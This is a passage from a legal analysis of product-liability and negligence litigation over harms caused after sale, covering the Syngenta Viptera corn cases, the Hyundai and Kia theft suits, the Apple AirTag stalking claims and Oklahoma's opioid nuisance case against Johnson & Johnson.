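Many courts apply the economic loss rule even between strangers, so Syngenta seemed well placed to win. Lungstrum accepted that this was not a minority view, but he looked at the law in each of the 22 states involved. Arkansas courts had never adopted the rule, and Minnesota's version covered only claims by buyers against sellers. A Michigan appeals court had refused to apply it when a burst water main damaged a business. Courts in only seven of the states had arguably applied the rule between strangers, mostly in cases about blocked access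 or public nuisance.

He predicted that the states' courts would not block these claims, because the usual reasons for the rule were weak here. Syngenta had allegedly foreseen this loss, the claimants were identifiable groups, and public corn prices made the damage measurable. His Kansas ruling cited Moran's StarLink opinion for some of this reasoning but went well beyond it. Moran had applied the reasoning to farmers whose own corn was contaminated, and had said that nobody else could recover for a price drop.

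It was also a federal judge's prediction of state law, and such predictions can be wrong, as the one in *Evans* was. A Canadian court had already found no duty in a similar case, *Hoffman v. Monsanto Canada*, partly because the losses were purely economic and the government had approved the product. An appeals court upheld that Saskatchewan decision in 2007. Lungstrum distinguished the case because the Canadian farmers had not alleged promises or a special relationship like those in the suit against Syngenta.

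### What industry codes added

The biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, had a policy on how companies should launch new genetically modified crops. The farmers argued that Syngenta had voluntarily undertaken to follow it and therefore owed them a duty to do so carefully. In *In re Syngenta AG MIR 162 Corn Litigation* (2017), Judge Lungstrum rejected that argument because Kansas law applies this kind of duty only to physical harm.

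In ordinary negligence cases, an industry's own code can still be evidence of what a careful company would have done, although it does not settle the matter. Syngenta's promises had already helped the farmers in 2015, when Lungstrum cited them as a sign of the close relationship between the company and corn sellers. He expressly avoided deciding whether the promises alone created a duty.

The farmers' experts said that good practice included honest communication, but Lungstrum would not let the farmers base a negligence claim on misleading statements unless they met the stricter requirements for misrepresentation. He also rejected any claim that Syngenta had a duty to recall the seed. The remaining duty therefore concerned how Syngenta brought Viptera to market, and was much narrower than a general duty to look after the product for its whole life.

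The farmers could still argue that Syngenta should have waited for China or launched Viptera on a smaller scale with more safeguards. Syngenta said a smaller launch would have made no difference, because some Viptera was bound to enter the corn supply and China tolerated none. But there was evidence that China tested only a small percentage of the kernels it received. The farmers had to show only that a limited launch would probably have avoided the ban, not that it would have kept out every Viptera kernel.

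### One market price, two answers on class actions

Claims over a fall in a crop's price seem well suited to a class action because they all concern the same crop and the same conduct by the company, and an economist can estimate the loss per bushel for the whole market. With a hypothetical loss of 10 cents per bushel, a farmer who sold 50,000 bushels lost $5,000, and one who sold 200,000 lost $20,000. Farmers proposed this kind of calculation in both the rice and the Syngenta cases. The people who sued Apple over stalking with AirTags had no such formula, and they failed to win class certification.

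Judge Perry refused to certify the rice farmers' classes in *In re Genetically Modified Rice Litigation* (2008). The farmers proposed a formula for calculating their losses from the price of rice on the Chicago Board of Trade, but they had sold their crops in different ways. Some sold at the day's price, while others had fixed a price months earlier or shared the proceeds of a cooperative. Some buyers used a separate government index or offered a flat price. Perry called the formula a "convenient shorthand calculation" that might help in a settlement but would not prove what any one farmer had lost. She suggested trying some test cases instead, and the litigation proceeded that way.

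Lungstrum reached the opposite result for corn in *In re Syngenta AG MIR 162 Corn Litigation* (2016). He certified a nationwide class for false-advertising claims and eight statewide classes for negligence and other state-law claims. Syngenta argued that local corn prices did not always follow the Chicago price. Lungstrum answered that if the Chicago price falls by 10 cents while a local price rises by 5, the local price might have risen by 15 without the fall. He had persuasive evidence that buyers generally started from the Chicago price, and a precedent from his own appeals court allowed him to rely on such a baseline.

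Syngenta also argued that some farmers had gained from the ban, for example by buying cheaper feed for their livestock. Lungstrum noted that the company had not identified anyone whose gains cancelled out the whole loss. He said the common questions about Syngenta's conduct and its effect on the market mattered more than any individual disputes.

The false-advertising claims failed before trial in 2017. They relied on a letter in which Syngenta told customers to expect Chinese approval in March 2012. Of more than 100 farmers questioned under oath, only one had seen the letter, and none said it was the reason they bought the seed. The negligence claims avoided this problem by using the market-price theory, which did not depend on what each farmer had read.

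In June 2017 a jury found Syngenta negligent towards the Kansas class, according to the *Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. The jury awarded $217.7 million. Syngenta signed a nationwide settlement in February 2018, before an appeals court had reviewed the ruling on its duty. The settlement was worth $1.51 billion, and the district court overruled the remaining objections that December, according to its *Final Order and Judgment*.

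Grabanski argues that the Syngenta litigation sacrificed accuracy for speed and left farmers with diluted payments. By her acreage figures, the settlement came to less than $18 an acre, compared with about $340 for rice. The comparison is rough, because the rice farmers alleged several years of losses and nearly half of the US rice crop was exported. Syngenta's payment was about 26% to 38% of the losses in the expert testimony she cites. But settlements normally reflect the risk of losing, and the farmers' theory that Syngenta owed them a duty could still have been challenged on appeal.

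### Legal seed and other people's grain elevators

Syngenta's best defence was that it had sold a legal product. American regulators had cleared Viptera, and if a seller must wait for approval in every important foreign market, foreign officials gain power over what American farmers can plant. Lungstrum replied that Syngenta had not shown that the agencies had approved the financial effects of its launch. He endorsed the farmers' comparison with a driving licence, which does not excuse careless driving. That answers the claim that approval gives complete protection, but Lungstrum left the importance of a market to be proved with evidence. A company may therefore learn which markets it should have waited for only after it has sold the seed.

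Syngenta also blamed others for mixing the grain, including the big traders Cargill and ADM. This argument had some force, since those companies handled the corn after Syngenta sold the seed. But in August 2016 the U.S. District Court for Kansas held that the federal Grain Standards Act barred claims over how others handled the grain. In 2017 Judge Lungstrum therefore threw out Syngenta's defences that the traders' conduct had broken the chain of causation and that others shared the fault.

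Even without that statute, the mixing would have been a weak superseding cause. As Moran had explained in the StarLink case, grain elevators routinely combined corn from different farms and generally had no equipment to test or separate it, so a seed company could hardly call the mixing unexpected. The better objection is that a trader might have limited the damage more cheaply than Syngenta could, and the Kansas jury had no opportunity to divide the damages between them.

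The settlement did not cover four exporters' suits. One of the exporters, DeLong, alleged that Syngenta's negligence had damaged its trade in corn and animal feed. In *The DeLong Co., Inc. v. Syngenta AG et al* (2023), Judge Lungstrum rejected DeLong's claim over Duracade, a later Syngenta seed with the same trait, but allowed the negligence claim over Viptera to continue.

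## Hyundai and Kia cars that were easy to steal

Farmers grew Syngenta's corn as the company intended, but the claimants against Hyundai and Kia had to explain why a carmaker should pay for what thieves did. The two companies had sold more than nine million cars in the United States, from model years 2011 to 2022, without an engine immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting unless the key sends the right code.

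In late 2020, teenagers in Milwaukee who called themselves the "Kia Boyz" began posting videos showing how quickly they could steal these cars, and thieves across the country copied them. Thefts of the two brands in Minneapolis rose by 836% from 2021 to 2022, according to Carrier Management (2025). The Illinois Attorney General counted more than 7,000 thefts in Chicago in 2022. Some thieves crashed the cars or used them in other crimes, in some cases killing people.

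Car owners, cities, insurers, injured people and state attorneys general all sought money or repairs. In December 2022 a judicial panel began grouping the federal suits into a multidistrict litigation (MDL) before Judge James Selna in California.

### Owners who never had a theft

The owners brought class actions alleging that the companies had sold them flawed cars without disclosing the flaw. They sued under state consumer-protection statutes and for breach of implied warranty, fraud by omission and unjust enrichment. These claims do not depend on a theft, because the usual measure of loss is the difference between what the buyer paid and what the flawed car was worth, and the buyer suffers that loss on the day of the sale.

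Suppose that buyers who knew about the missing immobiliser would have paid $300 less, a figure invented for illustration. The overpayment on nine million cars would then total $2.7 billion. An economist could estimate the real figure from market prices and apply it to every car in the class, whereas claims for actual thefts would require evidence about each theft and each owner's insurance. The thief is also almost irrelevant under this theory, because the buyer overpaid before any crime took place.

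According to Product Law Perspective (2023), the companies replied that no law required an immobiliser and that buying a car without one was the owners' economic choice. This objection is reasonable if the car was cheaper because it lacked the device, but less so if buyers did not know it was missing. The two sides agreed to settle in May 2023, before Selna ruled on these defences.

The settlement provided $145 million for owners' uninsured losses, or about $16 per car across nine million cars. PropertyCasualty360 (2023) lists payments of up to $6,125 for a lost car and $3,375 for a damaged one, plus costs such as car rental. Owners also got a free software upgrade to deter theft or, if their car could not take it, $300 towards an alarm or a steering wheel lock. Owners who had never had a theft were therefore part of the class, but they got no refund for overpaying for their cars.

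Some owners objected that the fund should have no cap or be worth at least $1 billion. Selna gave final approval in October 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Drivers' $145 Million Theft Deal Gets Final Stamp* (2024), no objector had adequately rebutted an expert's estimate that about $148 million would compensate the owners who submitted claims. The expert had already reduced that figure to account for the risk of losing the case.

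One objector had also argued that the cars had lost resale value. Hagens Berman, a law firm for the class, replied that the objector had no evidence and that the firm's own report would show the cars had held their value against comparable models. The state attorneys general later said that resale values had fallen, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States reach settlement with Hyundai and Kia over theft vulnerabilities*. Steady resale prices would have made it harder to prove at trial that the first buyers overpaid, although they would not prove that those buyers paid a fair price.

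On appeal, an objector, Rubin, argued that owners whose cars had not been stolen would receive "close to nothing". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected the argument in January 2026 because those owners could get a remedy that reduced the risk of theft. On the same day, it dismissed the arguments of a second objector, Donald Birner. Birner then petitioned the Supreme Court, which returned the petition on October 6, 2026 because of errors in its form and gave him 60 days to correct them, according to Hagens Berman's *Hyundai / Kia Car Theft Defect Class-Action Lawsuit* (2022), a page the firm keeps updated.

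### Did the thieves break the chain of causation?

Seventeen cities and towns in seven states wanted compensation for police time, damaged property and other public costs. Their main claims were negligence and public nuisance, though public nuisance claims over some other products have failed. The companies asked Judge Selna to dismiss the case, but he took the cities' allegations as true and dismissed only a claim under a Kansas City ordinance (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Regarding Motion to Dismiss*, 2023).

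The companies argued that the thieves' crimes were a superseding cause. They had sold these cars since 2011, but the wave of thefts began only after the videos appeared in 2020. They called the social media campaign an "extraordinary intervening act" and stressed that the cars complied with federal anti-theft rules. On this view, a company selling a legal car in 2011 could not have foreseen that teenagers would spread instructions for stealing it across the country.

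Selna found that foreseeability decided the question in all seven states. He readily concluded that car theft was foreseeable, calling it "the very foreseeable conduct that anti-theft devices specifically protect against".

The companies also cited cases in which a driver left the keys in a car, a thief took it and hurt someone, and the court refused to hold the driver responsible. Selna thought those drivers' carelessness was very different from a manufacturer's decision to sell millions of cars without anti-theft technology. On the videos, he relied on a ruling against the e-cigarette maker Juul, in which the court found that the spread of teenage vaping on social media did not make the resulting costs to public bodies unforeseeable.

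This reasoning is most convincing for the thefts themselves and for crashes caused by thieves driving recklessly. The drive-by shootings from stolen cars, which the cities also complained of, are a much less direct result of a missing immobiliser. But the years before the videos are a weaker defence for the companies than they may seem, because the videos spread a method that worked because of how the companies had built the cars. The list of affected models also runs to 2022, more than a year after the first videos.

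The thieves also chose these cars because they were easy to steal, whereas the crime in the California windshield case had nothing to do with the truck's alleged defect. The companies would therefore have trouble arguing that nobody could have expected the thefts.

### A duty to design, not to stop criminals

The companies also argued that they owed the cities no duty. In general, a business does not have to protect strangers from criminals unless it has a special relationship with either the strangers or the criminals. The cities did not claim such a relationship. Selna allowed the companies to appeal on this point before trial.

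In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the negligence claims under Wisconsin and Ohio law by two votes to one (*City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc*, 2025). The majority accepted the cities' distinction between a duty to control thieves and a duty to take reasonable care in designing and selling a car. Under Wisconsin law, everyone owes ordinary care to anyone they could foreseeably harm. Ohio's highest court had let Cincinnati sue gun manufacturers on a similar theory in 2002.

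New York law was less clear. In 2001, the state's highest court had ruled that gun manufacturers did not owe the relatives of people killed with handguns a duty to market and distribute the guns carefully. The court was concerned about the huge number of possible claimants and the long chain between a manufacturer and a shooting. The Ninth Circuit's *Order Certifying Question to the New York Court of Appeals* (2025) noted that the guns in that case had worked as designed, whereas the cities said the cars had a flaw, and that the gun ruling had followed a full trial. The judges therefore asked New York's highest court whether the carmakers owed the cities a duty.

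Business groups urged that court not to create a duty based only on crime being foreseeable. The case settled by April 3, 2026, before the court ruled, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had led the groups' brief. The settlement left the question unresolved in New York, where an answer could affect makers of many other products.

Columbia Gorge News reports that a judge held five of the cities, including Milwaukee and Buffalo, in contempt in 2025 for refusing to give the companies information. The cities had called the order to do so improper and too burdensome. *Kansas City, Missouri, to use Hyundai, Kia settlement proceeds for violence prevention* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Kansas City approved a settlement in September 2026 as part of a nationwide agreement. The city did not disclose the amount.

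### Immobilisers in Canada

The claimants could point to a safer design that the companies already sold. The cities alleged that Hyundai and Kia fitted immobilisers to all their cars in Europe and Canada and to some of their more expensive American models. They also alleged that immobilisers had become standard among the world's carmakers by the 1990s. The City of New York (2023) included a separate section in its complaint on how the companies departed from that standard.

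This kind of evidence is useful in risk-utility reasoning because a car already on sale in Canada shows that the alternative works and what it costs. Selna used it earlier in the analysis, when deciding whether the companies owed the cities any duty. He was persuaded by the cities' policy argument that the companies already fitted immobilisers abroad, that the burden of fitting them in the United States was "relatively slight", and that the harm from widespread theft was serious. The companies had also allegedly put immobilisers in some American cars, which suggested that they understood what the device was for.

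The comparison with other countries has a weakness, though, because some require immobilisers by law, and fitting them there may show only that a company obeyed the rules. The US standard requires a minimum level of theft protection but lets the manufacturer choose the device. Comparisons with cars that rivals sold in the US avoid this problem, since those companies faced the same standard.

Judge Bade, who dissented in the Ninth Circuit, thought the federal standard should have ended the cities' negligence claims. She thought regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice, which states could not take away by making them pay for not using immobilisers. Selna had rejected this defence because he read the complaint as asking for any reasonable anti-theft technology. Bade replied that the complaint mentioned "equivalent" technology only four times in 543 paragraphs. Selna had found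 other broad phrases, such as "industry-standard anti-theft measures", but the complaint was plainly about immobilisers. The majority did not decide whether federal law blocked the claims.

### A repair from the states

The attorneys general relied on laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. In December 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia settled with Hyundai and Kia for $9 million, according to Kelley Drye's *AGs Settle Two Car Manufacturer Multistates at the End of 2025*. Half was for owners whose cars thieves had damaged, and half covered the cost of the investigation. The states obtained agreed orders without a ruling that the companies had broken the law.

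The repairs could cost far more than the cash payments. The companies agreed to offer a free metal sleeve that protects the ignition, including to owners who were previously eligible only for software. Fortune (2025) puts the potential cost at more than $500 million. The companies must also fit immobilisers to all future cars they sell in the United States, under the terms that the Minnesota Attorney General (2025) published.

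This settlement casts some doubt on the software upgrade that most owners received as their remedy in the class action. The companies said the upgrade had reduced thefts, but the states alleged that thieves could still get round it. Minnesota's attorney general announced the deal alongside a man whose car had been stolen nine times, seven of them after a software fix. One owner's experience cannot show how often the software fails, but it is striking that the Ninth Circuit endorsed the upgrade as an effective remedy only a month later.

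### Insurers and people hurt in crashes

An insurer that pays for a stolen car can take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. About 200 insurers are using this right, known as subrogation, to try to recover what they paid. They sued Hyundai's and Kia's American subsidiaries and South Korean parents, but Selna dismissed the parents in 2024 because he found his court had no jurisdiction over them.

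The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on September 14, 2026 (Santiago, 2026, *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*). The judges noted that the parents had shipped most of their US-bound cars through California ports and had left immobilisers out of the American versions of models that had them as standard in Canada. They sent one remaining part of the jurisdiction test back to Selna and did not decide whether the parents were at fault. *Kia And Hyundai's Theft Mess Could Turn Into A $1B Legal Pileup* (Leong, 2026) puts the possible stakes at $1 billion.

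People injured by the thieves, and the families of those killed, would normally have to sue for negligence or a design defect. They would have to prove that an immobiliser would have prevented that particular theft and that the crash was a foreseeable result. Anyone who never bought a Hyundai or Kia, such as a pedestrian, cannot claim to have overpaid for one. The owners' settlement did not affect personal claims, according to FOX6 Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Kia, Hyundai thefts class action lawsuit settled*, and the states' restitution fund pays for damage to cars.

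The Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Wisconsin and Ohio would help such a person show that the companies owed a duty of care. But the decision is an unpublished memorandum, so other courts do not have to follow it.

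## Apple AirTags used for stalking

Apple introduced the AirTag in April 2021 for finding things like keys and bags. It costs $29, is about the size of a US quarter and has no internet connection of its own. It sends out a Bluetooth signal, and Apple devices within about 30 feet report where they picked it up, so the tag's owner can see the location on a map. So many people carry iPhones that a tag in a populated area is seldom out of range for long. A stalker who tapes an AirTag under someone's car can track it the same way, usually without having to get past any obstacle like the ignition in the stolen Hyundais and Kias.

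*Hughes v. Apple* began in December 2022 as a proposed class action for people stalked with AirTags. It has produced detailed early rulings on misuse but no decision on whether the AirTag is defective.

### What the victims alleged

Lauren Hughes, from Texas, and an anonymous woman from New York brought the first complaint, which alleged that Apple had ignored clear warnings (Hughes and Doe, 2022, *Class Action Complaint*). Staff at the National Network to End Domestic Violence had raised concerns within about ten days of the product's announcement. One of them, Corbin Streett, thought Apple had planned for stalking by a stranger on the street but not by "the person you come home to every day". In May 2021 a Washington Post reporter let a colleague track him with an AirTag and judged the safeguards insufficient. The women also cited two killings in 2022 in which the killer had allegedly used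 an AirTag to follow the victim.

The complaint was mostly about weaknesses in the protections Apple had built in from the start. iPhones warned their owners when an unknown AirTag was travelling with them, but at first only after 72 hours. Apple later cut the delay to an estimated four to eight hours. Android users got no automatic warning. A tag away from its owner eventually chimed, but only about as loudly as a normal conversation, and people were selling tags with the speaker disabled. Victims had to find the tag before they could switch it off.

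The women also objected to headlines that called the AirTag "stalker-proof", a phrase Apple later said reporters had chosen. By October 2023 the case had grown to 38 plaintiffs and 17 legal claims. The plaintiffs also wanted a court order to stop Apple's allegedly unlawful practices in designing and selling the tags, according to MacRumors' *California AirTag Lawsuit Widened to Include Dozens More Stalking Cases* (2023).

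### Apple's argument that the stalkers were to blame

Apple (2023) asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the whole case, arguing that it sought to hold the company liable for "third parties' intentional misuse". In March 2024 he dismissed most of the claims as inadequately pleaded but let the plaintiffs try again. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Partially Denying and Partially Granting the Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed three plaintiffs to continue with negligence and strict liability claims under California law. Although the judge had to assume that their allegations were true, he called the decision "a close question".

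Apple said it had no duty to control other people's conduct. Chhabria answered that Apple was being asked only to take reasonable care over its own product, not to control stalkers. The Ninth Circuit majority made the same distinction a year later in the car theft case. Under California law, everyone owes others reasonable care by default, so Chhabria had to decide whether public policy justified an exception for companies that make trackers.

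Apple's best precedent was *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), which arose from a crash caused by a driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-call service. A California appeals court accepted that such crashes were foreseeable but held that Apple had no duty to design iPhones that prevent them. Chhabria thought the AirTag was different because distracting drivers is incidental to a smartphone's many functions, while the "sole function" of a tracker is to track location. The plaintiffs' injuries came directly from that function, so the fact that the AirTag worked as designed counted against Apple.

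Imposing a duty would also have had different consequences here than for distracted driving. A duty to prevent distracted driving might have spread to the makers of maps, radios and make-up. California even encourages drivers to use their phones for some purposes, such as reporting accidents, whereas no state policy encouraged people to track others without consent. Apple urged the judge to consider the value of its whole location network, which families use to check on each other. He replied that the network would work just as well if Apple stopped making AirTags.

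Developers of general-purpose AI would prefer the reasoning in *Modisette*, since a chatbot has at least as many uses as a phone. But Chhabria's approach could apply to a feature with one narrow function.

An AirTag can warn the person being tracked, whereas nobody can make a kitchen knife that cuts vegetables but not people. This difference weakens a comparison made by some readers who commented on MacRumors' coverage of the litigation, who asked whether a shop would now have to pay when a customer stabs someone with a kitchen knife. The plaintiffs did not argue that selling a tracker is always careless, and Chhabria relied on that point when he dismissed one man's claim.

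The judge rejected the argument that the stalkers had broken the chain of causation. In California, a third party's act relieves the maker of liability only if both the act and the injury were unforeseeable, and stalking was an obvious use for a small, cheap tracker. But each plaintiff also had to connect their injuries to a weak safeguard, not just to the existence of the AirTag. Five of the 38 plaintiffs said they had been stalked in California, and their cases had different outcomes.

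- John Kirkman had tried to hide his new address from his estranged wife. She turned up there and frightened him and his daughter, and his iPad warned him about a tag only the next day. He needed several more days to find it, taped inside his bumper. His claims survived.
- Àine O'Neill, an actor in Los Angeles, learned from her phone that somebody had seen where she lived and worked. She could hear the tag but never found it, and she eventually moved back to Ireland. Her claims survived.
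- Hollye Humphreys ignored alerts for three days because she did not know what an AirTag was. Her claims survived too.
- Roger Derick Hembd heard a faint beeping and found a tag sewn into his son's Batman doll. The judge dismissed his claims because the safeguards seemed "(roughly) to have worked".
- Pamyla Luan described a year of threats and harassment, but the judge could not tell what part the AirTags had played. He dismissed her claims as well.

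For strict liability, Judge Chhabria ruled out the consumer-expectations test because the AirTag endangers the people its buyers track, not the buyers, and ordinary consumers do not know how safe a tracker could be. That left the risk-utility test, which California courts call the risk-benefit test. Apple objected that the plaintiffs had not described a feasible safer design, but they had suggested several improvements, and California law put the burden of justifying the design on Apple anyway.

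Apple also argued that strict liability covers only physical harm, while these plaintiffs mostly alleged fear and distress. It relied on the economic loss rule, but Chhabria pointed out that emotional harm, like a broken leg, is not a financial loss. At the hearing, he had called Apple's distinction "sort of an outmoded concept in California law", according to The Record.

### Victims outside California

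Most of the plaintiffs lived outside California. They argued that California law applied to them because Apple's software licence for iPhones and iPads specifies it. In November 2024 Judge Chhabria accepted this argument for plaintiffs who had those devices, so they had the benefit of California's rule on the burden of proof wherever in the country they lived.

Reports differ on what happened to plaintiffs who had no such device and lived outside California. Courthouse News' *Class thinned in Apple AirTag stalker suit* reported that the judge dismissed them from the case. Law360's *Hughes et al v. Apple, Inc* describes a narrower ruling that removed only their product liability claims, because California's own rules gave priority to the law of the place where the harm occurred. Midpage's *Hughes v. Apple, Inc* (2024) also describes a narrower ruling, in which the judge dismissed product liability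 claims for certain states whose law differed materially and kept the negligence claims. Some states do not recognise strict product liability, and others require the victim to prove that a safer design existed. The narrower account fits better with Judge Chhabria's statement, quoted by Courthouse News itself, that Apple had not displaced California law for the "other claims and plaintiffs".

The same ruling reinstated Luan as a plaintiff, since she now alleged more clearly that poor safeguards had let her stalker track her for two months. It removed Marissa Maginnis, who got an alert on the day her ex-husband allegedly planted a tag, and who quickly found and disabled it. Apple argued that many plaintiffs already knew their stalkers, and that some of their distress came from bad experiences with the police. Chhabria thought neither point excused Apple at this stage, though both could matter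 later in deciding how much harm the AirTag had caused.

### What the later safeguards prove

Apple kept adding protection after launch, some of it with Google, which makes Android.

| Date | Safeguard | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Alerts on iPhones and iPads, and a chime from a tag away from its owner | The alert allegedly took 72 hours |
| Within months of launch | Tracker Detect, an app for Android | The user had to start every scan |
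| February 2022 | Apple announced earlier alerts, louder chimes, a warning to buyers during set-up and a tool for finding hidden tags | Some features were not ready until later in 2022 |
| May 2023 | Apple and Google proposed a common standard for tracker alerts | It was only a draft |
| July 2023 | Google announced automatic AirTag alerts on Android | They came more than two years after launch |
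| May 2024 | Apple and Google released alerts for unknown trackers on both systems | They came three years after launch |

Apple described all but the last of these steps in its motion to dismiss. Gurman (2022) reported the February 2022 plans when Apple announced them. Apple dates the joint release to May 13, 2024.

The plaintiffs can argue that these changes prove a safer AirTag was possible from the beginning. Their best example is the faster iPhone alert, because Apple shortened the delay by changing its software, without a new tag or a competitor's help. Apple might answer that a very quick alert would go off whenever someone sat near another passenger's luggage on a train, and that people would learn to ignore it. Those false alarms would count against a faster alert under the risk-utility test, but it is hard to see how they could justify a three-day delay.

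Android alerts are a weaker example because Apple does not control Android and needed Google's cooperation. Even so, Apple chose when to launch AirTags. The judge in the Syngenta case thought a seed company could have met its duty by waiting for China's approval, and the AirTag plaintiffs could similarly argue that Apple should have reached an agreement with Google before launching.

The evidence rule against using later improvements to prove a defect limits this argument. If the company denies that a precaution was feasible, a plaintiff may still use the improvements to show that it was. The rule covers only improvements made after the injury, so each plaintiff's dates matter. Hughes allegedly found a tag in her wheel well in October 2021, before Apple announced its improvements. O'Neill got her first alert in late November 2022, nine months after Apple said it was working on a tool to locate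 hidden tags. She could ask why she still had no way to find the one on her car.

Apple cites the same history as evidence of reasonable care. It said it was the first company to build protection against unwanted tracking into a Bluetooth tracker, and that its safeguards had alerted the victims in nearly every incident in the complaint. The plaintiffs' lawyers had also sued Tile, a rival, and cited a Mozilla Foundation review that judged Tile's precautions worse than Apple's. This evidence helps Apple, but being more careful than Tile may not be enough. If Apple's network makes the AirTag a much better tool for stalkers, as the plaintiffs allege, reasonable care requires stronger safeguards.

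Chhabria did not choose between these readings. He said Apple's precautions were relevant to whether it had been careful, not to whether it had a duty to be careful. These precautions matter most in the negligence claim, since strict liability does not depend on carelessness. Chhabria also wanted a clearer timeline of which features existed when each plaintiff was harmed.

Apple's internal documents show that the company expected its safeguards to "deter as opposed to prevent malicious use", according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026). That is not very damaging by itself, since no lock or alarm stops every criminal. The plaintiffs can make more use of an acknowledgement that Apple "should have consulted domestic abuse organizations" about its tracking policy before shipping. It suggests that the company missed an inexpensive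 precaution, although Apple could say that it recognised this only with hindsight.

### From one class to dozens of suits

These differences in dates, phones and safeguards made a class action difficult. A week after his first ruling, Chhabria had already said it was "exceedingly unlikely" that he would certify a class seeking damages (Eslinger, 2024, *Apple AirTag Judge Open To Injunctive Cert. In Stalking Suit*). But he thought he would probably certify one seeking a court order to change Apple's conduct, at least for some claims.

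In June 2025 the plaintiffs asked for class certification, arguing that their negligence and product liability claims all depended on the same question. They proposed three nationwide classes of people "tracked without consent by Apple's AirTag", according to *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag ‘Stalking’ Victims Suing Apple* (Mealey's, 2026). Judge Chhabria refused in March 2026. MacRumors reports that he did so because state laws differ and each stalking incident is individual.

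Whether the alerts were too slow was an important question common to all the plaintiffs, because Apple designed the same alerts for everyone. But the answer would have settled few of their claims. Even if a jury decided that the alerts were too slow, Kirkman would still have to prove that a faster one would have helped him, and Maginnis would probably still lose. State law was another obstacle. The plaintiffs' lawyer said that roughly half the proposed class had Android phones, and those members could not rely on Apple's iPhone licence to bring them under California law.

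Stalking victims also had no shared financial loss like the car owners' overpayment or the lower prices corn farmers received for their crop. Many had never bought an AirTag, and fear for one's safety has no market price.

The class seeking a court order failed for another reason. Top Class Actions (2026), citing Law360, reports that the named plaintiffs could not show that stalkers would use AirTags on them again, as they had to in order to seek an order protecting the whole class. This rule makes it hard for victims to obtain a safer design for everyone, because someone who has found the tag and escaped the stalker has a strong claim for past harm but may struggle to prove a future threat. In the car theft litigation, state attorneys general secured a promise of immobilisers in future cars without having to show that a thief would target them personally.

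At a hearing shortly before the ruling, Chhabria compared the case to litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers (Atkins, 2026, *Apple AirTag Judge Compares Fight To Uber Sex Assault MDL*). The passengers in those cases make similar complaints about Uber's safety measures, but each assault is different. They sued separately, and a panel of judges grouped their federal suits into a multidistrict litigation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later refused to enforce any agreement between Uber and its passengers that would have prevented this grouping.

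Chhabria gave the AirTag plaintiffs 28 days to file their own cases. By early May 2026 Apple faced more than 30 individual suits, including one from Hughes. These plaintiffs no longer need to show that their experiences match, and they can use internal documents disclosed in the class case. But each must now pay a lawyer or find one willing to sue Apple over one person's injuries. Apple reportedly received more than 40,000 stalking reports in the AirTag's first three years. These reports do not prove stalking, but even if only a small share are accurate, most victims have not sued.

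Plaintiffs continued to file new cases through the autumn. *Two Detroit women are suing Apple over alleged AirTags stalking* (MacTech, 2026) covers a suit filed in August. In September a woman from Medford, Oregon, alleged that her ex-boyfriend had taped a tag under her car (Sellers, *Oregon woman sues Apple over ‘AirTag stalking claims*, 2026). She said she never received a warning (AppleInsider, *AirTag stalking victim says iPhone didn't warn her, so she's suing Apple*, 2026). If she is right, her case differs from those of the many earlier plaintiffs whose phones did alert them, however late. Later that month a Louisiana woman sued over tracking by an unknown person, according to her law firm's press release, *Lawsuit Filed Against Apple Alleging AirTag Design Enabled Covert Tracking* (Bradley/Grombacher, 2026).

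A lawsuit reported in October concerns tracking alerts that someone turned off using the iPhone's passcode (AppleInsider's *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled* (2026)). A partner would often know that passcode, unlike most strangers, and Streett had warned of the danger from partners in the weeks around the AirTag's launch.

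## Opioids and litter: who pays once a product has left the maker

Stalking with an AirTag injures a particular person, who can sue. When thousands of people misuse a product and the public pays to deal with the results, the claimant is more often a state or a city. Oklahoma sued over opioid painkillers and New York over plastic litter. Their attorneys general sued on behalf of the public, mainly for public nuisance, so neither case had to be certified as a class action. Both states lost, but Germany now charges producers by statute for litter much like New York's.

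### Oklahoma's $465 million judgment

In June 2017 Oklahoma sued three groups of opioid manufacturers, alleging that they had marketed their drugs deceptively. Purdue settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million. The state dropped every claim against the third, Johnson & Johnson (J&J), except public nuisance. After a 33-day trial without a jury, the judge found that J&J had run "false, misleading, and dangerous marketing campaigns" and ordered it to pay $465 million. This would fund 21 government programmes against opioid abuse for one year. The state wanted 20 years of funding, about $9.3 billion.

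In *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma overturned the judgment against the company by five votes to one. The majority accepted that opioids had done grave harm, but noted that few people died from taking them as prescribed. It also quoted the American Law Institute's view that most courts have rejected nuisance claims over products.

A public nuisance has to violate a public right, which the majority defined as a right to something everyone shares, such as a river or a road. Under that definition, thousands of individual injuries do not amount to a violation of a public right. Borrowing an example from an Illinois handgun case, the judges reasoned that if people had a public right to be safe from others' illegal use of lawful products, every brewer and bar could be liable for drunk driving.

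The majority also stressed that J&J had no control over its drugs after selling them. The drugs passed through wholesalers, pharmacies and doctors before reaching patients, and the company could not decide how any of them behaved. The judges said tort law does not oblige a manufacturer to track what customers do with its products. German tort law, by contrast, requires makers to monitor the products they sell. J&J also could not end the nuisance, because opioid addiction would continue even if it paid for all the programmes.

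Finally, the judges were concerned that liability would never end. People in Oklahoma normally have two years to bring a negligence or product liability claim, but a nuisance claim against a manufacturer is not subject to that limit. The trial judge had held J&J responsible for drugs that entered the market more than 20 years earlier.

J&J sold only 3% of Oklahoma's prescription opioids, yet the trial judge held it liable for the harm from all of them and deducted nothing for the other companies' settlements. A 3% share of the one-year cost would have been about $14 million. A company's share of sales is a crude measure of its responsibility here, because some of J&J's marketing named no brand and promoted the general idea that doctors were undertreating pain, which could have increased other companies' sales too.

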